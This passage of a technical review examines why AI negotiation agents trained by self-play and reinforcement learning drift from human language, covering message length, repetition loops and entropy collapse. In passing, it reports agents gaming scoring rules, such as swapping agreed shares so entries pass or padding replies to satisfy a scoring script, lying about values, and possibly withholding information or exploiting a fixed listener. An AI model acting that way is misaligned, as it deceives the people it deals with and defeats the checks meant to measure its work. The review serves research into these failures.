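Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for up to ten rounds, with two copies of the model playing 500 games in each round. Each game produced two dialogues, one from each player's side. They kept the dialogues that scored above the round's average, trained the model to imitate them, and used the updated model for both players in the next round. In the main experiments, they used no human negotiation dialogues, and both players changed together, as in the 2017 runs that drifted.

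Crowdworkers also played against the semi-competitive and cooperative models, producing 1,175 dialogues. Their pay depended mostly on the points they earned.

| | Semi-competitive, before | Semi-competitive, after | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in self-play | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Average score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreement in self-play | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
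| Agreement with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The rise in agreement is good evidence that the trained models still wrote usable English, because a person has to follow the conversation well enough to enter a matching division. The models' statements also became more accurate. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check messages for lies about values, impossible offers and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with such problems fell from 27% to 6% in semi-competitive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones.

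The scores don't show that the models became better bargainers. In the first semi-competitive round, the average score was 0.4, so the filter kept every dialogue that earned any points. Only about 34 of the 500 games ended in a deal, so the model was mostly learning to finish a game. In semi-competitive games with people, scores tended to be higher in later rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but the relationship disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded the failed games (−0.04).

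Drift is hard to judge from game scores because a model that fails most of its games at first can score much higher by learning the rules, even if its language also becomes somewhat harder to understand.

A better test starts with a model that can already play. Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on successful games, either from the 2017 human dataset or generated by GPT-4, and then ran three rounds of self-play. The table shows the average scores in games with people.

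| Source of the first training games | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, semi-competitive | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, semi-competitive | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, cooperative | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |

Scores with people rose at first, so joint training didn't immediately damage communication, but they fell in the third round in all three cases. The largest drop was from 5.8 to 3.6, while the same model's self-play score barely changed (5.8 to 5.6). Co-adaptation could produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the drop appears in only one round and the table has no error margins.

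The main cooperative run's scores with people also peaked, at 11.6, and then declined before the tenth round. After ten rounds, the model reached agreement with people 64% of the time. Even if every deal had produced the best possible total, which averages 15 points, its average score would have been only about 9.6. Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes didn't read all of an overly long message, and their entries then failed to match. The decline may therefore have come from wordiness, conventions that only the model's copies shared, or both.

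Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, or that stronger language models may resist the harmful effects of self-play. The number of games alone can't explain why their models' messages stayed readable, because ten rounds make 5,000 games, somewhat more than in Lewis and colleagues' published reinforcement learning run. The training method may matter as much as the model's strength, because imitating complete, successful English dialogues is a gentler change than using a score to adjust the probability of each word.

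### Shorter talk under one reward, longer under another

In 500 games of self-play per round, the models' dialogues became progressively shorter under the semi-competitive reward and much longer under the cooperative one. The number of different words fell under the semi-competitive reward but held steady and even grew under the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues also measured the entropy of short word sequences, which fell in semi-competitive games and stayed roughly constant in cooperative ones.

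Part of the change in vocabulary was probably due to text length, because under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.6, a text half as long has about a third fewer different words. Comparing samples of equal length would show whether the semi-competitive model's vocabulary had narrowed independently of length.

Players with a cooperative reward have a reason to write more. They can find the best total only if they learn who values each item most, and Liao and colleagues often saw cooperative models share their exact values. Cao and colleagues' prosocial speaker did much the same with symbols. A selfish player has less to gain from a long discussion because revealing its values may weaken its position.

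The filter may also explain the shorter dialogues. Liao and colleagues found that models which argued for too long often "go off the rails" and fail to agree. Those games score zero, so training leaves them out and the model learns from shorter ones. This could happen even if neither agent gained anything from brevity itself. But failed cooperative games also scored zero, and cooperative dialogues still grew, so the filter doesn't shorten dialogues under every reward.

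Early errors also complicate the comparison. Before training, the game program corrected an error in 56% of cooperative games and 14% of semi-competitive ones. It stopped a game after five errors in a row, which happened in 22% of cooperative games but only 1% of semi-competitive ones. Some cooperative dialogues may therefore have been short at first only because the program cut them off. As errors became rare (under 1% of games after training), the average length would rise even if the models negotiated no differently. This could explain growth only while the errors were disappearing. Comparing length in completed games alone, round by round, would remove much of the uncertainty.

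The opposite trends still make it unlikely that joint training always shortens messages, but the evidence comes from one model. Liao and colleagues tried Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B in preliminary runs, but those models scored above zero too rarely to improve. It is unclear whether newer models would show the same pattern. The two bargaining studies from April 2026 don't show whether they would, because both kept the partner fixed and neither reports message length.

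### When only one player can win

The strictly competitive reward produced the clearest drift in Liao and colleagues' experiments. Under this reward, a player that is about to lose can always enter a division that conflicts with the other player's and score zero instead of a negative number. Two rational players would therefore complete a deal only if it left them tied, and talking couldn't improve either player's result.

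Few training games earned a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a valid deal worth zero to both sides. The model reached agreement with itself more and more often, but by learning to enter the items its opponent should receive. Suppose the players agree that player 1 gets three books and player 2 gets three hats and a ball. Player 1 then enters the hats and the ball, and player 2 enters the books. The entries still add up to the whole pool, so the program accepts them, but each player receives the share they had agreed the other would get.

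This is semantic drift in how the agents used the agreement. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the small number of successful games, which let a few odd successes shape the training. The habit failed with other players. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement. Some people may have sensibly refused a losing deal, but a person who entered the agreed share would also have conflicted with the model's entry.

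## What makes messages shorter or longer

In Liao and colleagues' self-play, dialogues got shorter under a semi-competitive reward and longer under a cooperative one, although neither reward took length into account. Training can also affect length more directly through a penalty for each word, which makes a short message score higher than a long one with the same result. A limit on message length affects only the messages that reach it, and a limit on turns may lead agents to write more per turn. Discounting gives less credit to choices made long before the score arrives, so it can favour dialogues that end quickly. A partner who shares a convention with the speaker may understand one word where a stranger would need a sentence.

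The 2017 negotiators were not penalized for using more words, and they could give up after ten turns but didn't have to. The discount was therefore the only part of their reward formula that depended on length.

### The discount in the 2017 training

In Lewis and colleagues' training, a word's credit is the advantage (the score minus the running mean) multiplied by 0.95 for every step between that word and the end of the dialogue. Both the agent's and the partner's words count as steps. If a deal scores two points above the running mean, a word 10 steps from the end gets $2 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 1.20, and a word 40 steps from the end gets about 0.26. The credit halves roughly every 13.5 steps back from the end.

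| Outcome | Credit 10 steps from the end | Credit 40 steps from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 2 points above the mean | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Deal 1 point above the mean | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Deal 2 points below the mean | −1.20 | −0.26 |
| No deal, with a mean of 5 | −2.99 | −0.64 |

Suppose the agent's opening message leads to the two-point gain. Training strengthens the opening nearly five times as much if the deal comes after 10 steps as it does after 40. A below-average deal weakens the opening instead, and weakens it more if the deal comes quickly. Training therefore favours short negotiations when the deal is good and long ones when it is bad. If the quality of a deal is unrelated to how long it takes, these effects cancel on average and the agent has no reason to be brief.

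If Lewis and colleagues had discounted the score itself and subtracted a mean afterwards, a 7-point deal would count for 4.19 after 10 steps and 0.90 after 40. A 3-point deal reached in 10 steps would count for 1.80, so the agent would have good reason to accept poor offers quickly. Because they subtracted the mean first, a faster deal can earn more credit than a better one only when both are above average. For example, a deal one point above the mean after 10 steps earns the opening more credit than a deal two points above it after 40.

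The discount also depends on the length of the remaining dialogue, not the length of a message. An agent could shorten the dialogue by proposing a complete split in one long message, if that avoided several rounds of haggling.

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts averaged 7.2 turns per dialogue with people, compared with 5.3 for the supervised model. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that it accepted deals less quickly and bargained harder. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount, because rollouts choose messages by their undiscounted simulated scores, and it counts turns rather than words. Still, training with this discount didn't guarantee short negotiations.

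### Agents that fill the whole message

In human languages, more frequent words tend to be shorter. This pattern is called Zipf's law of abbreviation, and it is separate from Zipf's law about word frequency and rank. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) reports that the law of abbreviation holds in speech as well as writing, with word length measured in time, across 46 languages from 14 families. Galke and Raviv (2024) explain in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* that Zipf attributed the pattern to least effort, since short words are easier to produce and people save more effort when the words they use most are short.

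In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether artificial agents would follow the same law. A speaker network received one of 1,000 abstract items and sent a message to a listener network, which had to identify the item. Like words, the items varied widely in frequency. The most common appeared 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. The agents started with no language, and both learned from whether the listener was right.

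In the setting closest to human alphabets, the speaker had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, and could send at most 30 per message. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each item or word occurs.

| Code | Average length in symbols or letters |
|---|---|
| Agents without a length cost | 29.40 |
| Random typing with the same limit | 21.30 |
| Agents with a length cost | 7.22 |
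| English words | 3.68 |
| Arabic words | 3.14 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

Without a penalty for length, the agents used almost all of the available space and gave the longest messages to the most frequent items, the reverse of Zipf's law. The length limit by itself therefore did little to keep messages short.

Part of the messages' length was present before training. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) points out that a speaker picking symbols at random rarely picks the one that ends the message. With 40 symbols to choose from, its messages would average 40 symbols if there were no length limit. A limit of 30 lowers the average to about 21, and Chaabouni and colleagues confirmed that their untrained speakers behaved like this random process. Training then lengthened the messages by about eight symbols.

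To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues fed several codes to 50 untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages were in the listeners' internal representations. The trained agents' long messages were the furthest apart, which made them the easiest for an untrained listener to distinguish. Human words were closer together. A speaker that learns with such a listener succeeds more often with long messages, and it isn't penalized for their length.

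Galke and Raviv attribute the advantage of longer messages to the number of possible messages, which is $k^n$ for messages of length $n$ built from $k$ symbols. However, there are already 1,561 possible messages of at most three symbols, including the end marker, which is enough for the 1,000 items. Longer messages probably help because they can differ in more places, so a poorly trained network is more likely to detect some difference.

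Chaabouni and colleagues then added a cost to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,|m|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the listener's error, $|m|$ is the number of symbols in the message and $\alpha$ is the penalty per symbol. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the average length fell to 7.22 and frequent items got the shorter messages, as Zipf's law predicts. Training also slowed, and fewer runs succeeded. In a version with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 produced a nearly optimal code, but with larger penalties the agents never learned to communicate.

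These results may help explain the long turn in the 2017 transcript, because the negotiators also faced no penalty for long messages and some of them learned together. But a supervised negotiator has already learned from people when to end a turn, and its partner starts out able to read English. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents started with neither ability, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

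Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, used the same kind of game to look for conditions that would make the codes as short as human words. Their "lazy" speaker pays a cost per symbol that depends on the agents' accuracy:

$$\alpha(\text{acc}) = \frac{\text{acc}^{45}}{10}$$

The high power keeps the length penalty close to zero until the agents succeed. The penalty is about 0.0009 per symbol at 90% accuracy, 0.064 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%, so the agents can explore long messages first and shorten them later.

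An ordinary listener reads the whole message before guessing the item, while the "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol. Training minimises the impatient listener's average error over all those guesses, so a message that identifies the item early produces a lower error than one that leaves the useful part until the end.

Rita and colleagues compared agents with both changes, either one or neither. The lengths below give every item equal weight.

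| Speaker | Listener | Average length | Shorter messages for frequent items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 29.6 | No |
| Ordinary | Impatient | About 20 | Yes |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Close to 30 | No |
| Lazy | Impatient | 5.5 | Yes |

The most frequent 1,000 words in the four human languages they checked also averaged 5.5 letters. The shortest possible code would average 3.0 symbols.

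They also replaced one symbol at a time with a random one to see which symbols affected the listener's guess. In the ordinary agents' messages, only about 11% did, or 3.3 per message, and these came at the very end. With both changes, the share rose to 60% and the useful symbols moved to the beginning.

This explains why the lazy speaker made no progress with an ordinary listener. Shortening a message removed the useful symbols at its end, so accuracy fell. That reduced the length penalty to almost nothing, and the speaker went back to long messages.

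Chaabouni and colleagues used a length penalty to cut messages to about a quarter of their length with an ordinary listener. Their penalty was a constant 0.5, at least five times the maximum for Rita and colleagues' lazy speaker, and it stayed in place when accuracy fell. Rita and colleagues' conclusion that a lazy speaker alone fails to shorten messages therefore holds for their penalty schedule but not for length penalties in general. The impatient listener still seems useful, since combining it with the lazy speaker gave a frequency-weighted average of 3.8 symbols, about half the average under the constant penalty, and all six runs succeeded.

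People can be impatient listeners too, and some players in Liao and colleagues' games didn't finish reading long messages. In self-play, the listener is a copy of the agent that reads everything it receives, so the speaker doesn't face this pressure to be brief.

### How people shorten descriptions

People shorten their messages even without a penalty for length. In a repeated reference game, one player describes the same set of pictures to another over several rounds, and the descriptions become much shorter. In an example from 1960s research, a description such as "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" could end up as "martini".

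Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) studied this in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* with 83 pairs of people who communicated through a chat box. In each pair, a director described 12 abstract shapes made from tangram puzzle pieces, six times each, and a matcher clicked on the shape that seemed to fit. After every attempt, the director saw which shape the matcher had chosen, and the matcher saw the right answer.

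Directors used fewer words each round, and most pairs were close to perfect by the end. How much a director shortened a description depended on whether the matcher had chosen correctly the last time. Matchers also asked fewer questions. The share who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

The pairs dropped whole clauses and modifiers together rather than random words, and their final labels were mostly content words such as nouns and adjectives. Each pair mostly kept to its own labels, which differed from those of other pairs. Hawkins and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found that such labels don't carry over to a new matcher.

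A stranger who saw only the last round might therefore be as puzzled by a human pair as by a pair of agents. But the human convention depends on the conversation. The director knows that this partner has heard the longer description and can go back to that description with someone else. If reinforcement learning builds a shortcut into an agent's parameters, the agent may use it with everyone, including people who never saw it develop.

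*From partners to populations* (2021) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test whether an agent's short messages come from a convention with its partner or from language drift. After six rounds, the researchers replaced the listener with a new partner who knew nothing of the earlier rounds. If trained negotiators were given new partners in the same way, an agent that had only formed a convention should return to fuller messages, while one whose language had drifted would probably keep its shortcuts.

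### Training a language model to form conventions

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) reports that large language models don't naturally shorten their messages over a conversation as people do. Training the models on examples of people forming conventions helped them do so. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result without such examples, using a reward for success and a preference for fewer words.

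They trained a speaker based on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, in simulated games with a listener model. Each game had four images and repeated each one five times. For each turn, the method worked as follows:

1. The speaker wrote four descriptions of the target image.
2. The listener read each one, along with the history of the game, and guessed the image.
3. Among the descriptions that led to a correct guess, the researchers picked the shortest.
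4. They later trained the speaker to prefer it to every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

The listener can see earlier rounds, so a phrase that would have been too vague at first may work later. The shortest successful description therefore tends to get shorter as the game goes on, even though this procedure doesn't compare descriptions across rounds, and the speaker learns to shorten its messages in the same way. The listener's parameters stayed fixed while the speaker learned, but it could still follow a new convention within a conversation.

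In games with people, the speaker model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangram shapes, its descriptions became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. The model reused words from its earlier descriptions and mostly dropped function words such as "the" and "of", much as people do. Listeners also responded faster to its final descriptions than to those of competing models.

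Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers for success alone and for brevity alone. The speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. With the speaker trained only for brevity, accuracy fell almost to chance in a test on photographs with GPT-5-mini as the listener.

Some human speakers in the experiments kept writing long descriptions with new wording each time instead of shortening them, and their listeners took longer to respond. An agent that doesn't shorten its messages may therefore still write like some people, even if it is less efficient.

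This method trains a speaker to communicate efficiently with a listener model rather than with people, and a speaker can learn to exploit a fixed listener's faults. Sullivan and Koller argue that the method can't cause arbitrary drift because its objective is efficient communication with people, but the better evidence is that people understood the trained speaker well. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for brevity might leave out information the listener needs. This would be a serious problem in bargaining, where an agent may already gain from withholding information.

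### Whether brevity causes drift

A penalty per word can contribute to drift by giving the agent a reason to abandon full English sentences. In the earlier made-up example, the agent scores 7 points for a deal and nothing for a misreading. Suppose each word it uses now also lowers its score. The partner correctly reads the eight-word message "I'd like the hats, you take the rest" 90% of the time, and "hats me" 85% of the time. The single word "to" works only 20% of the time at first, but 90% of the time once the partner has learned to read it as a request for the hats. The table shows the average score after subtracting the word penalty.

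| Cost per word | Full sentence | "hats me" | "to", before the partner learns it | "to", after the partner learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.30 | 5.95 | 1.40 | 6.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.90 | 5.85 | 1.35 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 1.30 | 6.20 |
| 1 | −1.70 | 3.95 | 0.40 | 5.30 |

With a length penalty of 0.1, the agent does better with "hats me" than with the full sentence, though the partner misunderstands it slightly more often. A person could still understand "hats me". The message "to" is a poor choice at every penalty in the table when the partner is fixed, but it is the best choice at any penalty above zero when the partner has learned the code. A length penalty is therefore most likely to push agents away from human language when the partner is learning too.

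Drift can also let agents communicate more briefly. If two agents have come to use "I'd like the books" to mean a complete split, they can skip the messages that would have settled the remaining items. But they still need an incentive to be brief. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents used an entirely private code, yet nearly every message ran to the length limit when longer messages were not penalized.

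Drift and shortening can each occur without the other. The 2017 transcript contains drifted messages longer than ordinary human turns, while Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker became briefer and easier for people to understand. The evidence therefore favours separate causes, with a length penalty as one possible contributor to drift. However, this evidence comes mostly from games in which both players benefit when the listener succeeds, and neither Lewis and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues penalised their negotiators for using more words. A direct test would train negotiators with and without a length penalty, against both fixed and learning partners, and check how well people understood the messages.

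## What makes messages repetitive

The drifted turn from 2017 is long mainly because it keeps repeating two words. An agent can also repeat itself in sentences that each look normal, for example by making the same demand every turn or using the same few messages in every negotiation. These kinds of repetition have different causes, and a measure that detects one can easily miss the others.

| What repeats | Example from the negotiation game | Measure that registers it | Measure that can miss it |
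|---|---|---|---|
| Words within a message | "balls have zero to me to me to me…" | Type-token ratio or word entropy of the message | Message entropy, if the loops vary in length |
| A demand within a dialogue | "I will take the balls and hat", sent four times | Share of dialogues in which an agent sends the same message twice | Type-token ratio of each message |
| Messages across dialogues | Five different replies for a whole set of test scenarios | Number of different messages, or message entropy, across dialogues | Anything computed on one dialogue |

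An agent can have one of these habits without the others. Suppose it opens every negotiation with "I need the hats, you can have the ball" and then accepts whatever the partner offers. It uses only two messages across all its negotiations, even though neither message contains a loop and it never restates a demand within a negotiation.

### Loops within a message

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has just written. After "I love oranges. I love", a model usually gives "oranges" a higher probability than it does after "I love" alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect by feeding a transformer (the type of network behind today's large language models) up to 100 copies of a sentence in a row, using 1,000 sentences from each of three sources. After a single copy, the probability of the sentence's words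 rose in over 90% of cases. With more copies, it kept rising almost steadily until it leveled off, and it rose faster for sentences that had a higher initial probability.

A loop can also start from much less than a sentence. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that one repeated token is enough to set off the effect. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't appeared. The more often they inserted it, the more often the speech model said it over the next 20 seconds. The loops that the model fell into without inserted words mostly involved short, common words such as "of" and "you", and "to me" would fit that pattern.

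This evidence applies only partly to the 2017 agents. Xu and colleagues' model repeated whole sentences more readily than words or phrases. The agents were also gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that summarizes the text so far in a hidden state, which it updates after every word. A GRU could keep repeating a phrase even if the probability of repeating it didn't rise. If the hidden state is nearly the same after each "to me", the GRU's predictions for the next word will be nearly the same too.

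How the agent samples its words affects how long a loop lasts. Lewis and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.5, which squares each word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "to me" the agent either writes "to me" again or ends the message. If repeating is already the more likely option, squaring makes it even more likely, so the loop tends to last longer.

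| Probability of writing "to me" again | Average number of "to me"s, ordinary sampling | Average number, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 82 |

Low temperature therefore shortens weak loops and greatly lengthens strong ones. The extreme case is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that repetition is especially persistent under greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling helps because it occasionally picks a word that breaks the loop.

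A reward for the deal doesn't correct a loop if the partner responds to nine "to me"s as it would to one. It can even strengthen the loop by chance. In the example above, with a 0.5 probability of continuing and no discount, each decision to continue in a successful message raises the logit for continuing by 0.5, in units of the step size times the advantage, and the decision to stop lowers it by 0.5. A successful message with nine "to me"s contains eight decisions to continue and one to stop, so it raises the logit by 3.5. A successful message with a single "to me" contains only the decision to stop, so it lowers the logit by 0.5. One success with the long loop therefore cancels out seven with the short message. Long loops are rare enough at first that the two effects balance on average, but an individual run can have an early streak of them.

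Sometimes the reward directly favours repetitive messages. In the train-booking experiment in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, for example, one reply named the train four times and the day twice. The scoring script didn't penalise repetition, and listing more details raised the agent's chance of passing.

### Demands that an agent restates

Restating a demand can be good bargaining if the partner tends to give in. Suppose an agent demands a share worth 8 points, and the partner has a 30% chance of accepting each time. If the agent makes the demand up to four times, it gets the deal 76% of the time and averages 6.1 points. A compromise worth 6 points that the partner accepts 90% of the time would average only 5.4, so training favours repeating the demand.

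People can also leave. If a person has a 30% chance of accepting the demand and a 30% chance of walking away on each attempt, four attempts succeed only 49% of the time and average 3.9 points. The compromise is now the better choice, but an agent that has only practised with the compliant partner could not have learned this.

*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) counts exact repeats in the books, hats and balls game. When the reward updated the whole network, with rounds of imitation mixed in, 12% of dialogues contained a repeated message. Another agent in the paper first picks one of 50 internal codes for what a message should achieve, then writes the message. When the reward updated only the choice of code, 1% of dialogues contained a repeat.

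The second agent may still have restated its demands in other words, which a count of exact repeats would miss. In one of Lewis's examples, an agent offers its partner two hats and demands the rest, then later writes "2 hats to you, final offer". Lewis and colleagues say their reward-trained agents tended to rephrase a demand every turn. A researcher could catch this by comparing how successive messages propose to divide the items. Yarats and Lewis already had a network that could help, because it predicted after each message what deal the players would reach if the conversation stopped there.

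The self-reinforcement behind word loops may contribute too, because an agent's earlier messages stay in the text it uses to predict the next one. Self-reinforcement might also explain the repeated offers of a great deal in Pandey and colleagues' study, which involved no reward.

### The same few messages in every negotiation

The supervised model was already repetitive before it received any reward, since 76% of its self-play messages matched one in the training data. Yarats and Lewis found even more copying in a different supervised model trained on the same dialogues. Over 1,000 negotiations, it sent 751 different messages, only 18% of them new, and it sent "deal", "ok" or a simple variation 815 times. Their agent with internal codes had also only imitated people, but it sent 875 different messages, 60% of them new, and used those short replies 245 times. Repetition evidently depends on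 the network's design as well as the data.

A low sampling temperature narrows the choice of words further without changing the network. Suppose the model gives "deal" a probability of 0.4 as the next word and ten other words 0.06 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "deal" rises to about 0.82, and the entropy of the choice falls from 3.0 to 1.3 bits. Some of the supervised model's tendency to agree could therefore come from the temperature.

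Reinforcement learning can then reduce the variety again. Researchers who train language models with rewards call a severe loss of variety entropy collapse. A recent account comes from Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a policy-gradient update changes the entropy $H$ of a choice roughly in proportion to

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big]$$

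Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of option $a$ (a word, or in a simplified case a whole message), $A(a)$ is its advantage, and $L(a)$ is its log probability minus the average log probability. Entropy falls when a likely option scores well or an unlikely one scores badly, and rises in the other two cases.

The earlier example with three messages shows how these effects add up. The English and odd messages always succeeded, and the garbled one always failed.

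| Message | Probability | Advantage | Contribution to the entropy change, in bits times the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.038 |
| Odd but successful | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.002 |
| Garbled | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.022 |

The total change is −0.058, so the agent's choice becomes more predictable. Most of the drop comes from making an already common message more likely. A supervised negotiator is in a similar position if its most common messages also tend to work best.

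Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to use software tools and solve competition maths problems. GRPO, an algorithm that reuses each batch of samples for several updates, reduced the models' entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, which draws new samples for every update, reduced it much less. Lewis and colleagues' training was closer to RLOO in this respect, so the 90% figure is probably a poor guide to their agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a milder case, a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. As the agent repeated what had worked, it tried fewer alternatives and had less chance of finding something better.

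There are good reasons to doubt that collapse always happens. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits could bias training towards lower entropy. With higher-precision numbers, the entropy of one algorithm that had collapsed rose rapidly instead, so some reported collapses may have been numerical artefacts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the measured entropy changes and closely related formulas. The suggested reason is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while the training used a different optimiser. This mismatch may matter less for negotiation, since *Rethinking Action Spaces* used plain gradient descent in its reward training.

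In the same negotiation experiment, changing what the reward trained reversed the effect. Word-by-word reward training left the agent with five different replies, but when the reward updated only the choice of internal code, the agent's number of different replies rose from 58 to 202. That agent asked about preferences, varied its offers and insisted on key items. The two agents earned similar scores, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent has kept its variety. Similarly, in maths, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a training method that drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems on one test.

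A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\beta H$ to the quantity that training maximises and so favours less predictable choices. Petrenko and colleagues object that a fixed $\beta$ can't respond as entropy changes during training, so they double the strength of their correction when entropy is below its starting level and halve it when entropy is above. *Rethinking Action Spaces* used a related penalty during imitation, which made the agent use its internal codes more evenly. The best reward after later training was 7.27 with the penalty and 4.23 without it, because an agent that starts with too little variety has little to explore.

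Neither remedy favours variety within English over other kinds of variety. An entropy bonus on individual words rewards a new spelling mistake as much as a new polite request, so it could make an agent less repetitive while speeding up its drift.

### How few messages the task requires

The game may also require only a small repertoire of messages. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a sender saw an 8-bit number and sent a single symbol to a receiver that had to reproduce the number. The receiver already knew the last $k$ bits, so the message only had to supply the other $8-k$. The agents started with no language and had at least 256 symbols to choose from, enough to give each of the 256 possible numbers its own.

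In the successful runs, the agents' messages mostly carried little more information than the task required. For example, when the receiver already knew five of the eight bits shown to the sender, the messages carried close to 3 bits. Successful training moved the message entropy close to this minimum whether it started above or below it. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating on a larger code. Training with REINFORCE required a small entropy bonus, but the messages stayed near the minimum even with a stronger one. Very large bonuses prevented the agents from learning to communicate.

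A small bargaining example shows what this could mean for wording. The pool of three books, three hats and a ball has 32 possible divisions, so naming any of them equally often takes 5 bits. Suppose, though, that a pair of agents settles every game with one of four divisions, each equally often. Naming the division then takes only 2 bits. If a person has eight equally likely ways to propose each of the four, the entropy of that person's proposals is

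$$H(M) = I(M;D) + H(M \mid D) = 2 + 3 = 5 \text{ bits}$$

The first term is what the message $M$ reveals about the division $D$, and the second is the variety in wording. An agent that keeps one wording for each division loses 3 bits of variety but can still propose every deal. If the partner can rule out two of the divisions from its own item values, 1 bit is enough to identify the proposal. The agent with five replies could send at most 2.3 bits per message, which is enough for four proposals and an acceptance.

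The comparison is limited because Kharitonov and colleagues' agents had no English to drift from and shared the same goal, while a negotiator may gain by revealing less than its partner needs. When the researchers allowed messages of several symbols, entropy also rose further above the minimum as the number of possible messages grew. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and entropy across many invented languages, but did not call this strict minimisation.

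An agent that uses only a few different messages doesn't necessarily repeat words within them. For example, an agent's only four messages can all be ordinary English sentences with no repeated words. Looping a word or phrase a varying number of times raises message entropy, because each length makes a different message.

### Whether the repetitions stand for quantities

Batra suggested that agents could repeat a word to ask for several copies of an item, which would make the loops useful. The simplest version of this idea, in which each "to me" claims one item, fits the transcript badly because some messages have more "to me"s than any pool had items. The second message on Lewis's slide has nine. Two later messages begin "balls have a ball", but one continues with seven "to me"s and the other with five and a stray "to".

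The count could instead stand for points, because every pool is worth 10 to each player and nine, seven and five are all possible scores. It could also show how strongly the agent insists, without representing an exact number. The slide shows neither the item values nor the final entries, so the exchange isn't enough to tell which interpretation is correct.

A test would need many dialogues from a drifted pair, along with each player's values and entries. If the repetitions are only a loop with a constant chance of continuing, each extra "to me" should be rarer by the same factor, whatever is in the pool. If they count items, the number of repetitions should track the number of items claimed and never exceed the number in the pool. A correlation still wouldn't prove that the partner used the count, as a result from Kharitonov and colleagues shows. When the receiver already knew the entire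 number, the sender's messages still carried information about it, but shuffling the messages among games barely changed the receiver's accuracy, because the receiver was ignoring them.

The same method would work for "to me". A researcher could change seven repetitions to five, leave the rest of the dialogue unchanged and see whether the partner enters a different division. Repeating this across many dialogues would show whether the divisions change in the way the supposed code implies. If the entries stayed the same, the partner would be ignoring the count.

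Neither Lewis's slides nor the published paper reports such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on the 2017 agents. Lewis and colleagues released their code, so a researcher could train new pairs in which both agents learn, although the new pairs might drift into different phrases.

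## Training methods that hold agents to human language

Researchers have also changed how the agent learns by mixing human text back into its training, penalising wording that people would be unlikely to use, tying its words to pictures, and using the reward to train only its choice of what to propose. Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2020, and some of the best evidence comes from agents that translate sentences rather than bargain.

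### Mixing imitation with reward

Lewis and colleagues followed every four reward updates with one imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples. Over 4,086 simulated conversations, that comes to about 1,020 imitation updates, or four human examples per conversation.

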